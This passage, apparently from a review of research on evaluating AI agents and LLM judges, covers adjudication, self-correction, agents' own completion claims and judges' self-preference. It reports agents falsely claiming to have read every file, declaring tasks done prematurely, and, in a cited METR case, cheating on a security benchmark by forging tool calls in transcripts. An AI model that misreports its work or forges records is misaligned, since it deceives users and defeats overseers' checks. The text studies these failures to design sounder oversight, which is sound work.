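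The experiment used 378 actions from nine games with scripted players. A player proposes an action, estimates its chance of success and lists arguments for and against it. The adjudicator sets a target number and may add a bonus or penalty to the roll of a 20-sided die. Epstein kept the original rolls, so only a different ruling could change an outcome. For example, one player claimed a 60% chance of success and rolled a 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

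Under fixed rules, a formula sets the target. Under bounded adjustment, a model starts from the formula's result and must give a reason for any change. Under free judgement, the model sets the target itself. The panel consists of four models that each judge freely, and its ruling is the median of their estimated chances of success.

| Method | Outcomes changed on a re-run | Outcomes that differ from fixed rules | Actions that succeed |
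|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | None | – | 271 |
| Bounded adjustment | 2.9% (Opus 5), 6.1% (Gemini) | 18 to 20 | 258 to 279 |
| Free judgement | 15.9% (Opus 5), 13.5% (Gemini) | 38 to 47 | 251 to 287 |
| Panel | Not re-run | 40 | 279 |

The panel turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. It therefore changed the outcome of 40 actions but raised the number of successes by only 8, from 271 to 279. Comparing only the success rates, 72% and 74%, would understate how much the choice of adjudicator matters to the players whose outcomes changed.

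These results also bear on how many disputes reach an adjudicator. Under free judgement, replacing Opus with Gemini changed 17.5% of outcomes, but rerunning the same model changed 14.7% on average, so most of the disagreement between the two models could be random variation. A company that sent every such disagreement to an adjudicator could be paying mainly to resolve that variation. Giving the judges a firmer starting point could prevent many of these disputes.

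The experiment measures how stable the rulings are, and Epstein makes no claim about which ones are right. The fixed rules always return the same ruling, but they use the player's own estimate without checking it, so an overconfident player gets an easier target. Bounded adjustment may be more stable partly because it stays close to those rules. The evidence comes from one exercise and re-runs of two models.

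#### Does disagreement within a panel identify doubtful rulings?

The panel departed from the fixed rules only slightly more often when its members were far apart (10.5% of actions) than when they were close together (9.1%), although Epstein expected its rulings to be least dependable when its members disagreed most. Members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

This is a reason to test a trigger like Bousetouane's before relying on it. It doesn't show that such triggers fail, because a departure from the fixed rules isn't necessarily a mistake.

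A trigger also has to compare the right numbers. On one action, a panel member set a target of 11 and added 3 to the roll, while another set a target of 17 and added 9. The targets differ by 6, but both rulings give the action a 65% chance of success. A trigger based on the targets would have sent the action to the adjudicator even though the two members had given it the same odds.

A team that can adjudicate only some cases could start with those its conclusions depend on. One of the exercise's published findings, about whether a new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work, rested on 15 rulings. The number of games that supported it changed every time Epstein re-ran a judge. Another finding rested on 190 rulings, and only one re-run changed it, in one game out of nine.

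### When every evaluator makes the same mistake

An adjudicator that reviews only disagreements can't catch a mistake that all the evaluators share. Hamdi and colleagues accepted 104 unanimous classifications without further review, so if all three judges missed the same fault in one of them, GPT-6 Astra could not have added it.

Confidence doesn't solve this problem either. JEV gave its verdict a probability of 1 on 2,332 items and matched the benchmark's label on 97.8% of them, which leaves about 50 mismatches. JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of these items, so asking GPT-6 for a second opinion would have changed almost nothing.

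The human review in *JEV-as-a-Judge* gives examples of such cases. On 55 of the 990 items, JEV and GPT-6 gave the same verdict and the benchmark's label contradicted both. A procedure triggered by disagreement between the judges would have skipped all 55, which Li and colleagues found only because the benchmarks had labels.

The items came from three benchmarks. RewardBench covers general preferences between answers, JudgeBench covers difficult questions in areas such as maths and coding, and HaluEval tests whether evidence supports an answer.

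| Benchmark | Items | People agreed with the label | People agreed with the judges | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 14 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| JudgeBench | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| HaluEval | 26 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| Total | 55 | 9 | 30 | 16 |

People confirmed that both judges were wrong on only nine items. They decided that the label was wrong on another 30, most of which were HaluEval answers labeled as hallucinations even though the supplied evidence supported them. They found no clear answer for the other 16, although both judges had given a definite verdict.

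With the uncorrected labels, the count of shared errors would have been 55 instead of nine. Correcting the labels also reversed a ranking. On the 240 HaluEval answers in the review, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 scored 86.7% before the corrections. Afterward, GPT-6 led by 98.3% to 95.8%.

Without gold annotations, a live service wouldn't discover even the nine confirmed errors this way.

Adding more models may not help. Epstein describes a question in a benchmark on Australian clinical policy that eight AI systems all got wrong. An AI auditor reviewing the answer key then sided with them against the original policy source. An adjudicator should therefore check the evidence directly and not treat the number of evaluators on one side as evidence.

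### Two adjudicators can give different rulings

Human adjudicators also disagree. In *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested agents that turn an engineer's written brief into input for design software. The software decides where to put a limited amount of material to make a part as stiff as possible. A script compared each agent's specification with a reference, but a brief can have more than one reasonable interpretation, so Wang ruled on 41 contested outputs. Yang later ruled on the same outputs without seeing Wang's verdicts or knowing which system had produced each output. They agreed on 33, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.60.

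Eight disagreements may not sound like many, but they made a clear difference to one system's score. When Claude Opus 5.5 worked from the text of the briefs alone, its score depended on whose rulings counted:

| Who had to accept a contested specification | Correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Both | 37 |
| Yang | 39 |
| Wang | 42 |
| Either | 44 |

Adjudication also affected one of the paper's main comparisons. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol tools for building and inspecting the geometry raised its score from 37 to 44. This improvement was not statistically significant before adjudication (p ≈ 0.18). It became significant under Wang's rulings (p ≈ 0.039), but reversing a single ruling could raise p above the usual threshold of 0.05. The safest approach is to publish the results under each adjudicator's rulings, as Yang and Wang did.

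Their second opinion also has limits. Both adjudicators are authors of the paper. Wang ruled alone on the later experiments and knew which version of the system had produced each output.

How often adjudicators agree also depends on the kind of question. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the researcher and Claude gave the same ruling on 93% of the HaluEval items they reviewed, but on only 58% of the preference items from RewardBench. A second adjudicator is therefore most useful for questions of preference, where they are most likely to disagree with the first.

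### Random audits of agreed cases

To find out how often agreed verdicts are wrong, a team can have people review a random sample of them. One small audit of this kind covered 20 of the 827 items on which JEV, GPT-6 and the label all agreed. People confirmed the verdict on 18, found no clear answer on two and overturned none. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because finding no errors in a random sample of 20 would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 14% (95% upper bound), or roughly 115 of the 827 items.

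Agreed cases deserve this attention because there are usually many of them. JEV and GPT-6 gave the same verdict on 882 of the 990 items and disagreed on 108. Suppose 2% of the agreed verdicts were wrong and an adjudicator misjudged 10% of the disputed items. The agreed cases would then contain about 18 errors and the disputed ones about 11, so even a perfect adjudicator would leave most of the errors in place.

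A moderate sample can reveal a serious problem without giving a precise error rate. If a team reviews 100 of 1,000 agreed verdicts and finds three wrong, its best estimate is 30 errors in total, but the true number could plausibly be from about 6 to 85.

The reviewers shouldn't know that the evaluators agreed on an item, because they might then look less carefully. Li and colleagues mixed their 20 agreed items with the disputed ones and hid which were which. Epstein recommends publishing the size of the audit, who carried it out and how often they disagreed with the judge. His own experiment hasn't been audited yet, but he plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the models' rulings.

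An audit can also lead to repairs. If reviewers find that every evaluator accepted a refund to the wrong person, the team can write a check for that mistake and run it on all the earlier cases, including those where the evaluators agreed.

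## What happens when an agent decides that its own work is done?

A judge usually sees an agent's work only after the agent has stopped, and in many systems the agent itself decides when to stop. After each tool result, the model either calls another tool or reports that it has finished. The software that runs this loop could test the result before letting the agent stop, but someone has to write that test for each kind of task. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, name about a dozen agent frameworks that instead use the model's own signals in deciding when to end the run.

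One such signal is a call to a function named `done()`. In a telecoms task from tau2-bench, the agent had to get a connection speed of at least 200 Mbps. The measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, but the agent called `done()` and the run ended.

Wang and colleagues tested how well models track their progress by having them end each message to the customer with a tag for the current stage, then comparing the tags with the actual state of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage at least 87% of the time before they changed anything and after the task was complete, but at most 12% of the time in between. Models with this weakness mostly named a stage they had already passed. GPT-6 Astra's tags contained a formatting error, but if that is ignored, they were always right in the middle of a task and right only 48% of the time after completion, when the wrong tags described the work as unfinished.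 A loop that relies on these reports can therefore stop too early or run too long.

In a separate scripted test, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the model needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no closer to being finished. Some of these reports may have referred to the model's own part of the task, but software that reads only the tag would close the whole task.

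### Self-correction without outside feedback

In *Self-Refine* (2023), one model writes an answer, then repeatedly comments on it and revises it until it meets a stopping condition. *Reflexion* (2023) has an agent write down what went wrong in one attempt and read the notes before the next. Both methods rely on the model to diagnose its own mistakes, but in Reflexion the agent first receives a signal from the environment about how the attempt went.

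That signal mattered a great deal. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated earlier experiments with and without the correct answers. When the experimenters had the answers, they ended the loop as soon as the model was right. Otherwise, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

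| Model and benchmark | First answer | Loop ends when the answer is right | Two rounds of unaided correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

If the experimenters stop the model once its answer is correct, its score can't fall, and even random guessing would raise it. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't tried would correct half of its mistakes in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table. When the correct answers weren't used to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones on GSM8K more often than the reverse.

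Huang and colleagues also found that some of Self-Refine's success came from a poor initial prompt. On a task that requires writing a text that includes given concepts, a better prompt raised the first attempt's score to 81.8, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

Newer models are better at correcting their own answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and found that unaided correction now improves results on average, especially where the model can check its answer against explicit constraints. One task, which is hard to solve but easy to check, was to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on this task, and no model changed more than 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, that share reached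 13.25%, and the strongest models gained only a point or two.

Haiku did worse after revision in the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns. Stav and colleagues didn't compare self-correction with other uses of the extra computation. Huang and colleagues found that debate among copies of a model scored 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

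### Agents that test their own work

Agents can run their code and inspect the files they produce, so they have more evidence than a model that only rereads its answer. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1. LLM judges located the point where each agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point and ran the benchmark's official tests to see whether the agent's own check had reached the right conclusion.

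The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired about half of those they detected. When an agent reported an error, the solution was wrong in 93% of cases, but only 52% of the solutions that passed the agent's check were correct.

The last figure is low partly because most first solutions were wrong. The published averages imply that about 31 in 100 were correct. About 28 of those 31 passed the agent's check, but about 27 of the 69 wrong ones also passed.

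Self-checking is still worthwhile, since the work agents did after their first complete solution raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on average. The results suggest that an agent should usually keep working if it finds a fault, and that someone else still needs to check the work if it finds none.

Stricter thresholds in the agent's own tests may not help much. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 failed engineering programs, and only 11 had tests too loose to detect a meaningful numerical error.

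### One agent under three evaluators

For some goals, no check that an agent can run on its own computer will show whether it has succeeded. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an agent that spent six weeks trying to find users for a real website. The agent judged its own cycles by whether they had produced a new way of analysing the problem, and it accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed at zero or flat. After the operators brought in an outside evaluator that looked for real results, the agent moved from writing analyses to releasing changes. The operators had changed both the goal and the evaluator, so we can't tell from this case which change mattered.

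Park and Choi then ran a controlled experiment in which an agent edited the signup pages of a test website to get more people to sign up. In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, and rejected ones were discarded. Each of the three evaluators had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles.

A program simulated the website's visitors and calculated signups from four features of the pages: whether they had a clear button to click, how large they were, how many steps the signup took and how long the text was. Each run used the same random numbers throughout, so chance couldn't make a good change look bad. The agent didn't know the formula and had no network connection to the simulator. Park and Choi confirmed that there was no connection at the start of each run by having the agent try to fetch a secret text stored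 beside the simulator.

The evaluators worked like this:

- **The agent's own verdict** accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and explained why the edit should help.
- **A strong judge**, a more capable model than the agent, read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could make a page too heavy.
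- **The outside measurement** accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 30 of them (56%) brought none. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| | Own verdict | Strong judge | Outside measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted changes that brought no improvement | 10 (56%) | 4 (44%) | 0 |
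| Real improvements rejected, of 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Best signups reached, average of three runs | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Signups at the end, average of three runs | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

All three groups finished well above the starting average of 33.3, because the original pages had obvious faults. In one run where the agent judged its own work, it removed two unnecessary steps, rewrote the headline, added a clear button and then dropped a verification step. Signups rose from 33 to 104. It then added a claim about the site's popularity, an email box and a customer's testimonial, each with a confident explanation, and signups fell to 91. Across the three runs, declines like this left results 19% below the best reached.

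The judge prevented some of these losses, but all four of the useless changes it accepted lowered signups. For example, it approved a redesigned headline area with a list of benefits, and signups fell by 23. It also rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 signups, because it suspected they had broken some links.

#### When the judge could see the answer

Park and Choi repeated the experiment with a goal that anyone could check by reading the pages. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge now accepted every change that met an additional requirement and rejected every one that didn't. The agent still judged its own changes badly, and half of those it accepted brought no improvement.

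In an earlier version of this control, 17% of the changes the judge accepted brought no improvement. That figure fell to zero only after Park and Choi stopped cutting the judge's input short and gave it the exact changes and its past verdicts.

They conclude that what an evaluator can see matters more than how good the evaluator is. They argue that a better judge won't be enough when success depends on something outside the transcript.

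#### How far does this evidence go?

The experiment is too small to show how good the judge was. The judge accepted nine of the 18 changes, and four of those nine (44%) were harmful, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 79%. Picking nine changes at random would separate good from bad at least as well about 32% of the time. Changes within a run also build on one another, so they provide less information than 18 independent trials would.

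Park and Choi point out that the outside measurement's perfect record isn't a finding either, because the measurement accepted only changes that raised signups, and the experiment counted an error only when signups failed to rise. The measurement's lead in final signups is more informative, but its three runs ended at 130, 117 and 92, and the lowest is close to the judge's average of 86.7. Park and Choi don't claim that the order would hold in a larger study.

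They also tested only one judge, so they couldn't measure how much a better one would help. In Im's study, a stronger judge reading the same transcripts passed far fewer of the bad conversations.

The control task was easier as well as more visible. Counting words and form fields takes much less skill than predicting how visitors will react to a testimonial. In the main task, the judge could read all four features that determined signups, but not how much each one counted. A human marketing expert would have had the same difficulty. Park and Choi cite research on real websites where, by some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible didn't improve results.

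A judge may have the relevant evidence and not use it. Advani gave LLM judges the trajectories of customer-service agents and asked whether each task was complete. Each judge was scored on how often it rated a false claim of success as more doubtful than a true one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. A simple program trained on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When each could flag 10% of the trajectories for human review, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%, though half of the program's flags were false alarms. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages. They ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

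Park and Choi's conclusion is therefore right about goals like signups, where a judge without the figures can only predict them. But the judge's quality matters when the evidence is in the transcript, because the result then depends on whether the judge notices the evidence and interprets it correctly.

Their experiment also shows how an outside measurement can mislead. Dropping the verification step counted as an improvement because more people signed up. The judge had rejected one such change on the grounds that it would only add unverified accounts, and many companies would agree. Real measurements are also slower and noisier than a simulator's. A company that accepted a change only after a clear rise in signups would reject useful maintenance work and some improvements too small to detect.

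Measurements seem to help mainly by blocking bad changes. In three more runs, the agent learned only whether the evaluator had accepted its change, not how many people had signed up. Signups still reached 110.0 on average, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the signup counts.

### Claiming to have read files

An evaluator can catch some false claims without outside measurement by checking them against the log of the agent's tool calls. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection was small enough for the model to read in full. The prompts asked the agents to explain what they had reviewed and did not pressure them to hide anything.

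The researchers measured coverage from the tool calls. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. An LLM judge then compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent had and hadn't read.

Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Their reports on those 774 incomplete reviews fall into three groups:

| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
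|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have read everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it made a false claim or hid the gap. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI had trained its earlier model o3 to admit failure by rewarding it for doing so on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

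These claims could do harm. The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (77%), but at least their users knew about the gap.

In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are extra copies of the agent that share the work. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews, but depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading about what the agent had left out.

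The rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The study used only five scenarios, and the researchers designed them to be demanding after simpler collections of files failed to produce the behaviour reliably. But the study shows that current agents falsely claim to have completed tasks they could have finished. Advani's results can't show this, because they come only from tasks that agents had failed.

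### Records the agent can't write

An evaluator should check a claim of completion against a record that the agent can't write, the same condition that Rhodes sets for mechanical checks. Which record to use depends on the claim:

| Claim | Record the agent writes | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| "I read every file" | Final report | The software's log of tool calls |
| "All the tests pass" | Summary of its test run | A new run of tests stored where the agent can't edit them |
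| "The flight is booked" | Last message to the customer | The airline's reservation database |
| "Signups have risen" | Progress notes | The website's signup records |

In the flight example, the booking agent does change the reservation database, but this is acceptable if it can create the entry only by making a real booking. The check should rely on a record that the agent can't produce without doing the work.

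A transcript contains messages written by the agent, along with tool calls and results that the surrounding software normally records. An evaluator that treats every part of the transcript as equally reliable may accept the agent's statement that a refund went through without noticing that the refund tool returned an error.

Even a log of tool calls is trustworthy only if the agent can't tamper with it. Smyth and colleagues cite a case investigated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Agents trying to cheat on a security benchmark had broken into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 contained clear evidence of forged tool calls.

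*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) turns this principle into a stopping rule. According to the paper, a model can easily write "DONE" or mark its own checklist "APPROVED". In the paper's system, the agent must support its final claims with receipts from a ledger of its actions. Fixed code then checks, for example, whether the values match and whether the action succeeded. If any check fails, the agent receives the reason and has to continue.

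A rule like this can confirm only what the ledger covers. It could establish that an agent published a new page, but not that the page attracted customers. The system also needs a limit on time or spending, because an agent that can't satisfy the checks might otherwise keep trying forever. When the agent reaches the limit, the system should report the task as unfinished.

When a company has no suitable record to check a claim against, it might ask a fresh session of the same model to review the work. The new session doesn't have to defend earlier decisions, but it may miss the same errors as the agent. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, models accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

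## Do models favour their own output when they judge?

A fresh session of the same model is one of several ways in which a judge can overlap with the maker of the work:

| Overlap | Example |
|---|---|
| Same session | An agent writes a report, then decides whether the report is good enough |
| Same model | A new session of the model reads the finished report |
| Same family | Another model from the same developer reads it |
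| Shared errors | A model from a different developer reads it but has the same misconception |

A common rule is that the maker and the checker must be separate. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed it by using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score other models' answers and excluding both judges' families from the models being scored. But the scored models included two of Google's Gemma models, and Google also makes Gemini, so it isn't obvious where a family ends.

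Separating the judge from the agent that did the work could help with two problems. A model judging its own work may favour it, or may overlook a mistake because it would have made the same one. A judge from another developer avoids the first problem but can still share the agent's mistakes. In most research on self-preference, a model judges finished answers in a new session, so the results don't cover the extra difficulties that arise when an agent declares its own work done.

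### Is the judge's own answer simply better?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested models as judges of news article summaries. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. This suggests that models favour their own output because they recognise it.

Some of this preference can be explained by the quality of the answers. A strong model that beats a weak rival on every question should choose its own answer every time. Later researchers therefore used questions with known correct answers and counted only the cases where the judge chose its own answer over a better one.

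If a judge got a question wrong, the question is probably difficult for it, so it may not be able to tell which of two answers is right. A judge that chose at random in these cases would pick its own wrong answer half the time, even with no preference for its own output.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the parts of the usual measure of bias like this:

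bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − r)

Here a is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, u is how often it chooses its own answer when that answer is worse, and r is how often it chooses its own answer when that answer is better. Suppose a is 60%, r is 75% and u is 50%. The bias is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.05. The judge wrongly chooses its own answer in 20% of comparisons and wrongly rejects it in 15%, so the bias is small even though 35% of its choices are wrong. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on u.

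### The proxy test

To find out how much of u is favouritism, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with somebody else's:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference model's answer.
2. Have the judge compare the two, and record the probability it gives to choosing its own.
3. Find answers to the same question from other models that are also worse than the reference answer.
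4. Have the judge compare each of these with the reference answer, and average the probabilities it gives to choosing them.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the difference over all such questions.

A judge that is merely unsure should choose other models' wrong answers as often as its own, so the difference should be about zero. Here are four of the results, with the middle column calculated from the other two:

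| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Chose another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, maths problems | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths problems | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The study reran four earlier experiments in this way, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method would have reported. In 44% of the experiments, no bias remained or the judges favoured other models' output. On the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more willing to choose another model's inferior summary than an inferior one of their own. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends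 on its judgement.

One wrong answer may be more tempting than another, so Roytburg and colleagues also ran the comparison using only other models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but noisier.

The 89.6% is an average, though, and the bias that remained was larger in bigger models. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the difference for the Qwen2.5 family rose steadily from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 points at 72 billion. The Llama models showed a similar rise, though all of these models are now old. The average may therefore understate the problem for large models, which people are more likely to use as judges. But large models also give fewer worse answers that they could favour. The 72-billion-parameter model gave only 50 in this test, compared with 173 for the smallest model.

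### Judges that favour other models

Yang and colleagues tested newer models with a different method. They had 20 models answer the same 100 questions, then had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each answer out of ten. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times. The baseline was how often the model picked a given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

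Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

Seven of the 20 models were poor judges, picking the better of two clearly unequal answers less than 80% of the time. The other 13 were better at recognising quality, but most still weren't neutral. Six favoured their own answers by more than eight percentage points, four favoured other models' answers by more than eight, and three fell in between.

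It is less clear that these models chose answers because they had written them. A judge that favours bullet points and also writes with them will pick its own answers more often than the baseline, even if it favours anyone else's bullet points just as much. The baseline can't remove this effect, because it averages over other models' styles. The two scoring models may also have missed real differences in quality. Their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66, and human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal in 79.8% of cases, though the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases.

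A judge model that prefers its own style distorts a ranking of models as much as one that favours answers because it wrote them. The remedy depends on the cause, though, since hiding which model wrote an answer does not remove a preference for bullet points.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by having the judge pick the better answer on each of five criteria: relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most criteria won overall. In four models that strongly preferred their own output, this cut the bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three must have been much smaller. Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict was less reliable. It sometimes increased the bias slightly in this study, and Roytburg and colleagues found that it increased self-preference in Qwen models.

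### What happens when the judge is told whose work it is?

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) removed differences in writing style by having models select sentences instead of writing them. Ten models were given a list of 200 one-sentence ingredients for a story, such as events, characters and settings. Each model chose 20 that would work well together, and repeated the task 30 times. Each model still had recognisable habits, and a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

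All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7, without being told where each came from. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score than the rest. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, averaging 4.88 for its own and 3.79 for the rest, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

Chae and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. After this adjustment, judges still favoured their own selections by a small margin of 0.18 points. This preference came from Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave most selections one of two adjacent scores. Without those two judges, the preference was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). Another analysis kept all ten judges, allowed each its own bias, and also found no significant preference on average. The biases varied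 considerably between judges, so some may favour themselves while others do the reverse, as Yang and colleagues found.

In a second experiment, the judge read a label describing the work as "your own selection" or as coming from another language model. Half of the labels were false. The researchers paired selections that the judge had scored about equally when it didn't know who had made them. These are the average scores:

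| Who really made it | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The author named on the label changed the score by more than 0.4 points, while the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. Compared with their scores for unlabelled work, six judges scored work labelled as their own higher and work labelled as others' lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as others'.

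The effect also appeared when the same models judged research proposals on a ten-point scale. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1, so the label doesn't make a judge more generous in every respect.

A team can easily avoid this by removing any statement of authorship before the judge sees the work. That is harder when an agent reviews its work in the same session, because the conversation already shows who produced it. Chae and colleagues didn't test whether such clues have the same effect as a label. They also used only tasks without correct answers, and a judge that can run a test may pay less attention to the author.

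### A benchmark whose judge is also a contestant

Benchmark designers can't always keep judges separate from contestants, because the models they trust most as judges are also ones they want to test. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 16 agent systems searched hospital records to answer questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An agent could answer yes or no, or say that the records lacked the necessary data or were medically ambiguous. GPT-5.5 was a contestant, helped produce the reference verdicts, and judged parts of the agents' reports.

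GPT-5.5 came first, with 76.1% of its verdicts correct. A script compares each verdict with the reference, so GPT-5.5 couldn't have favoured itself as a judge here. But it could have gained an advantage through the reference verdicts, which were decided by a vote between GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chatrath and colleagues point out that all three agreed on 556 of the 750 cases, where GPT-5.5's vote made no difference. They also had clinicians review a sample, and the clinicians agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts and 18 of the 24 decided two to one.

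This is good evidence for the benchmark's broad results but doesn't settle which model came first. If a quarter of the reference verdicts in the 183 split cases are wrong, as in the sample, there are about 46 errors, while GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 5 by only about four cases. It isn't clear which model any errors would favour, because the two other voters could also have shifted the reference towards their own families' answers. The clinicians read the models' reports instead of searching the records themselves, so they might have missed evidence that all three models had missed.

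GPT-5.5 was the only judge on two measures. One was the share of an agent's claims that the cited evidence supported. The five OpenAI systems averaged 0.965 on this measure, ahead of every other group, while the two Claude systems averaged 0.877. GPT-5.5 itself ranked fourth of the five OpenAI systems, which Chatrath and colleagues take as a sign that the judge wasn't favouring its own model.

That check is weak. The five scores run from 0.961 to 0.971, and the researchers treat differences of up to 0.02 on this measure as noise, so GPT-5.5's rank among them means little. The check also can't detect a preference for the whole OpenAI family. But the software the agents ran in is another plausible cause of the gap. The OpenAI systems all ran in Codex, which may lead agents to cite evidence more carefully. Six unrelated open-weight models that all ran in another program also scored fairly close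 to one another.

On the other measure, whether a report covered the required findings, GPT-5.5 gave Claude Opus 5 the highest score (0.843) and itself 0.763. It gave the same answer 97.9% of the time when it marked reports again, but a biased judge can be just as consistent. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the direct test would be to repeat the marking with an independent judge, which they haven't yet done.

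### Different models can make the same mistake

A model may be a poor check on its own output even if it doesn't favour that output, because a new session of the same model evidently repeats many of its mistakes. For *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on 148 cases. Depending on the system, 48% to 64% of the wrong verdicts (calculated from the published averages) were on cases where it gave the same wrong verdict in all three runs. In some of these cases, the reference may be wrong rather than the system.

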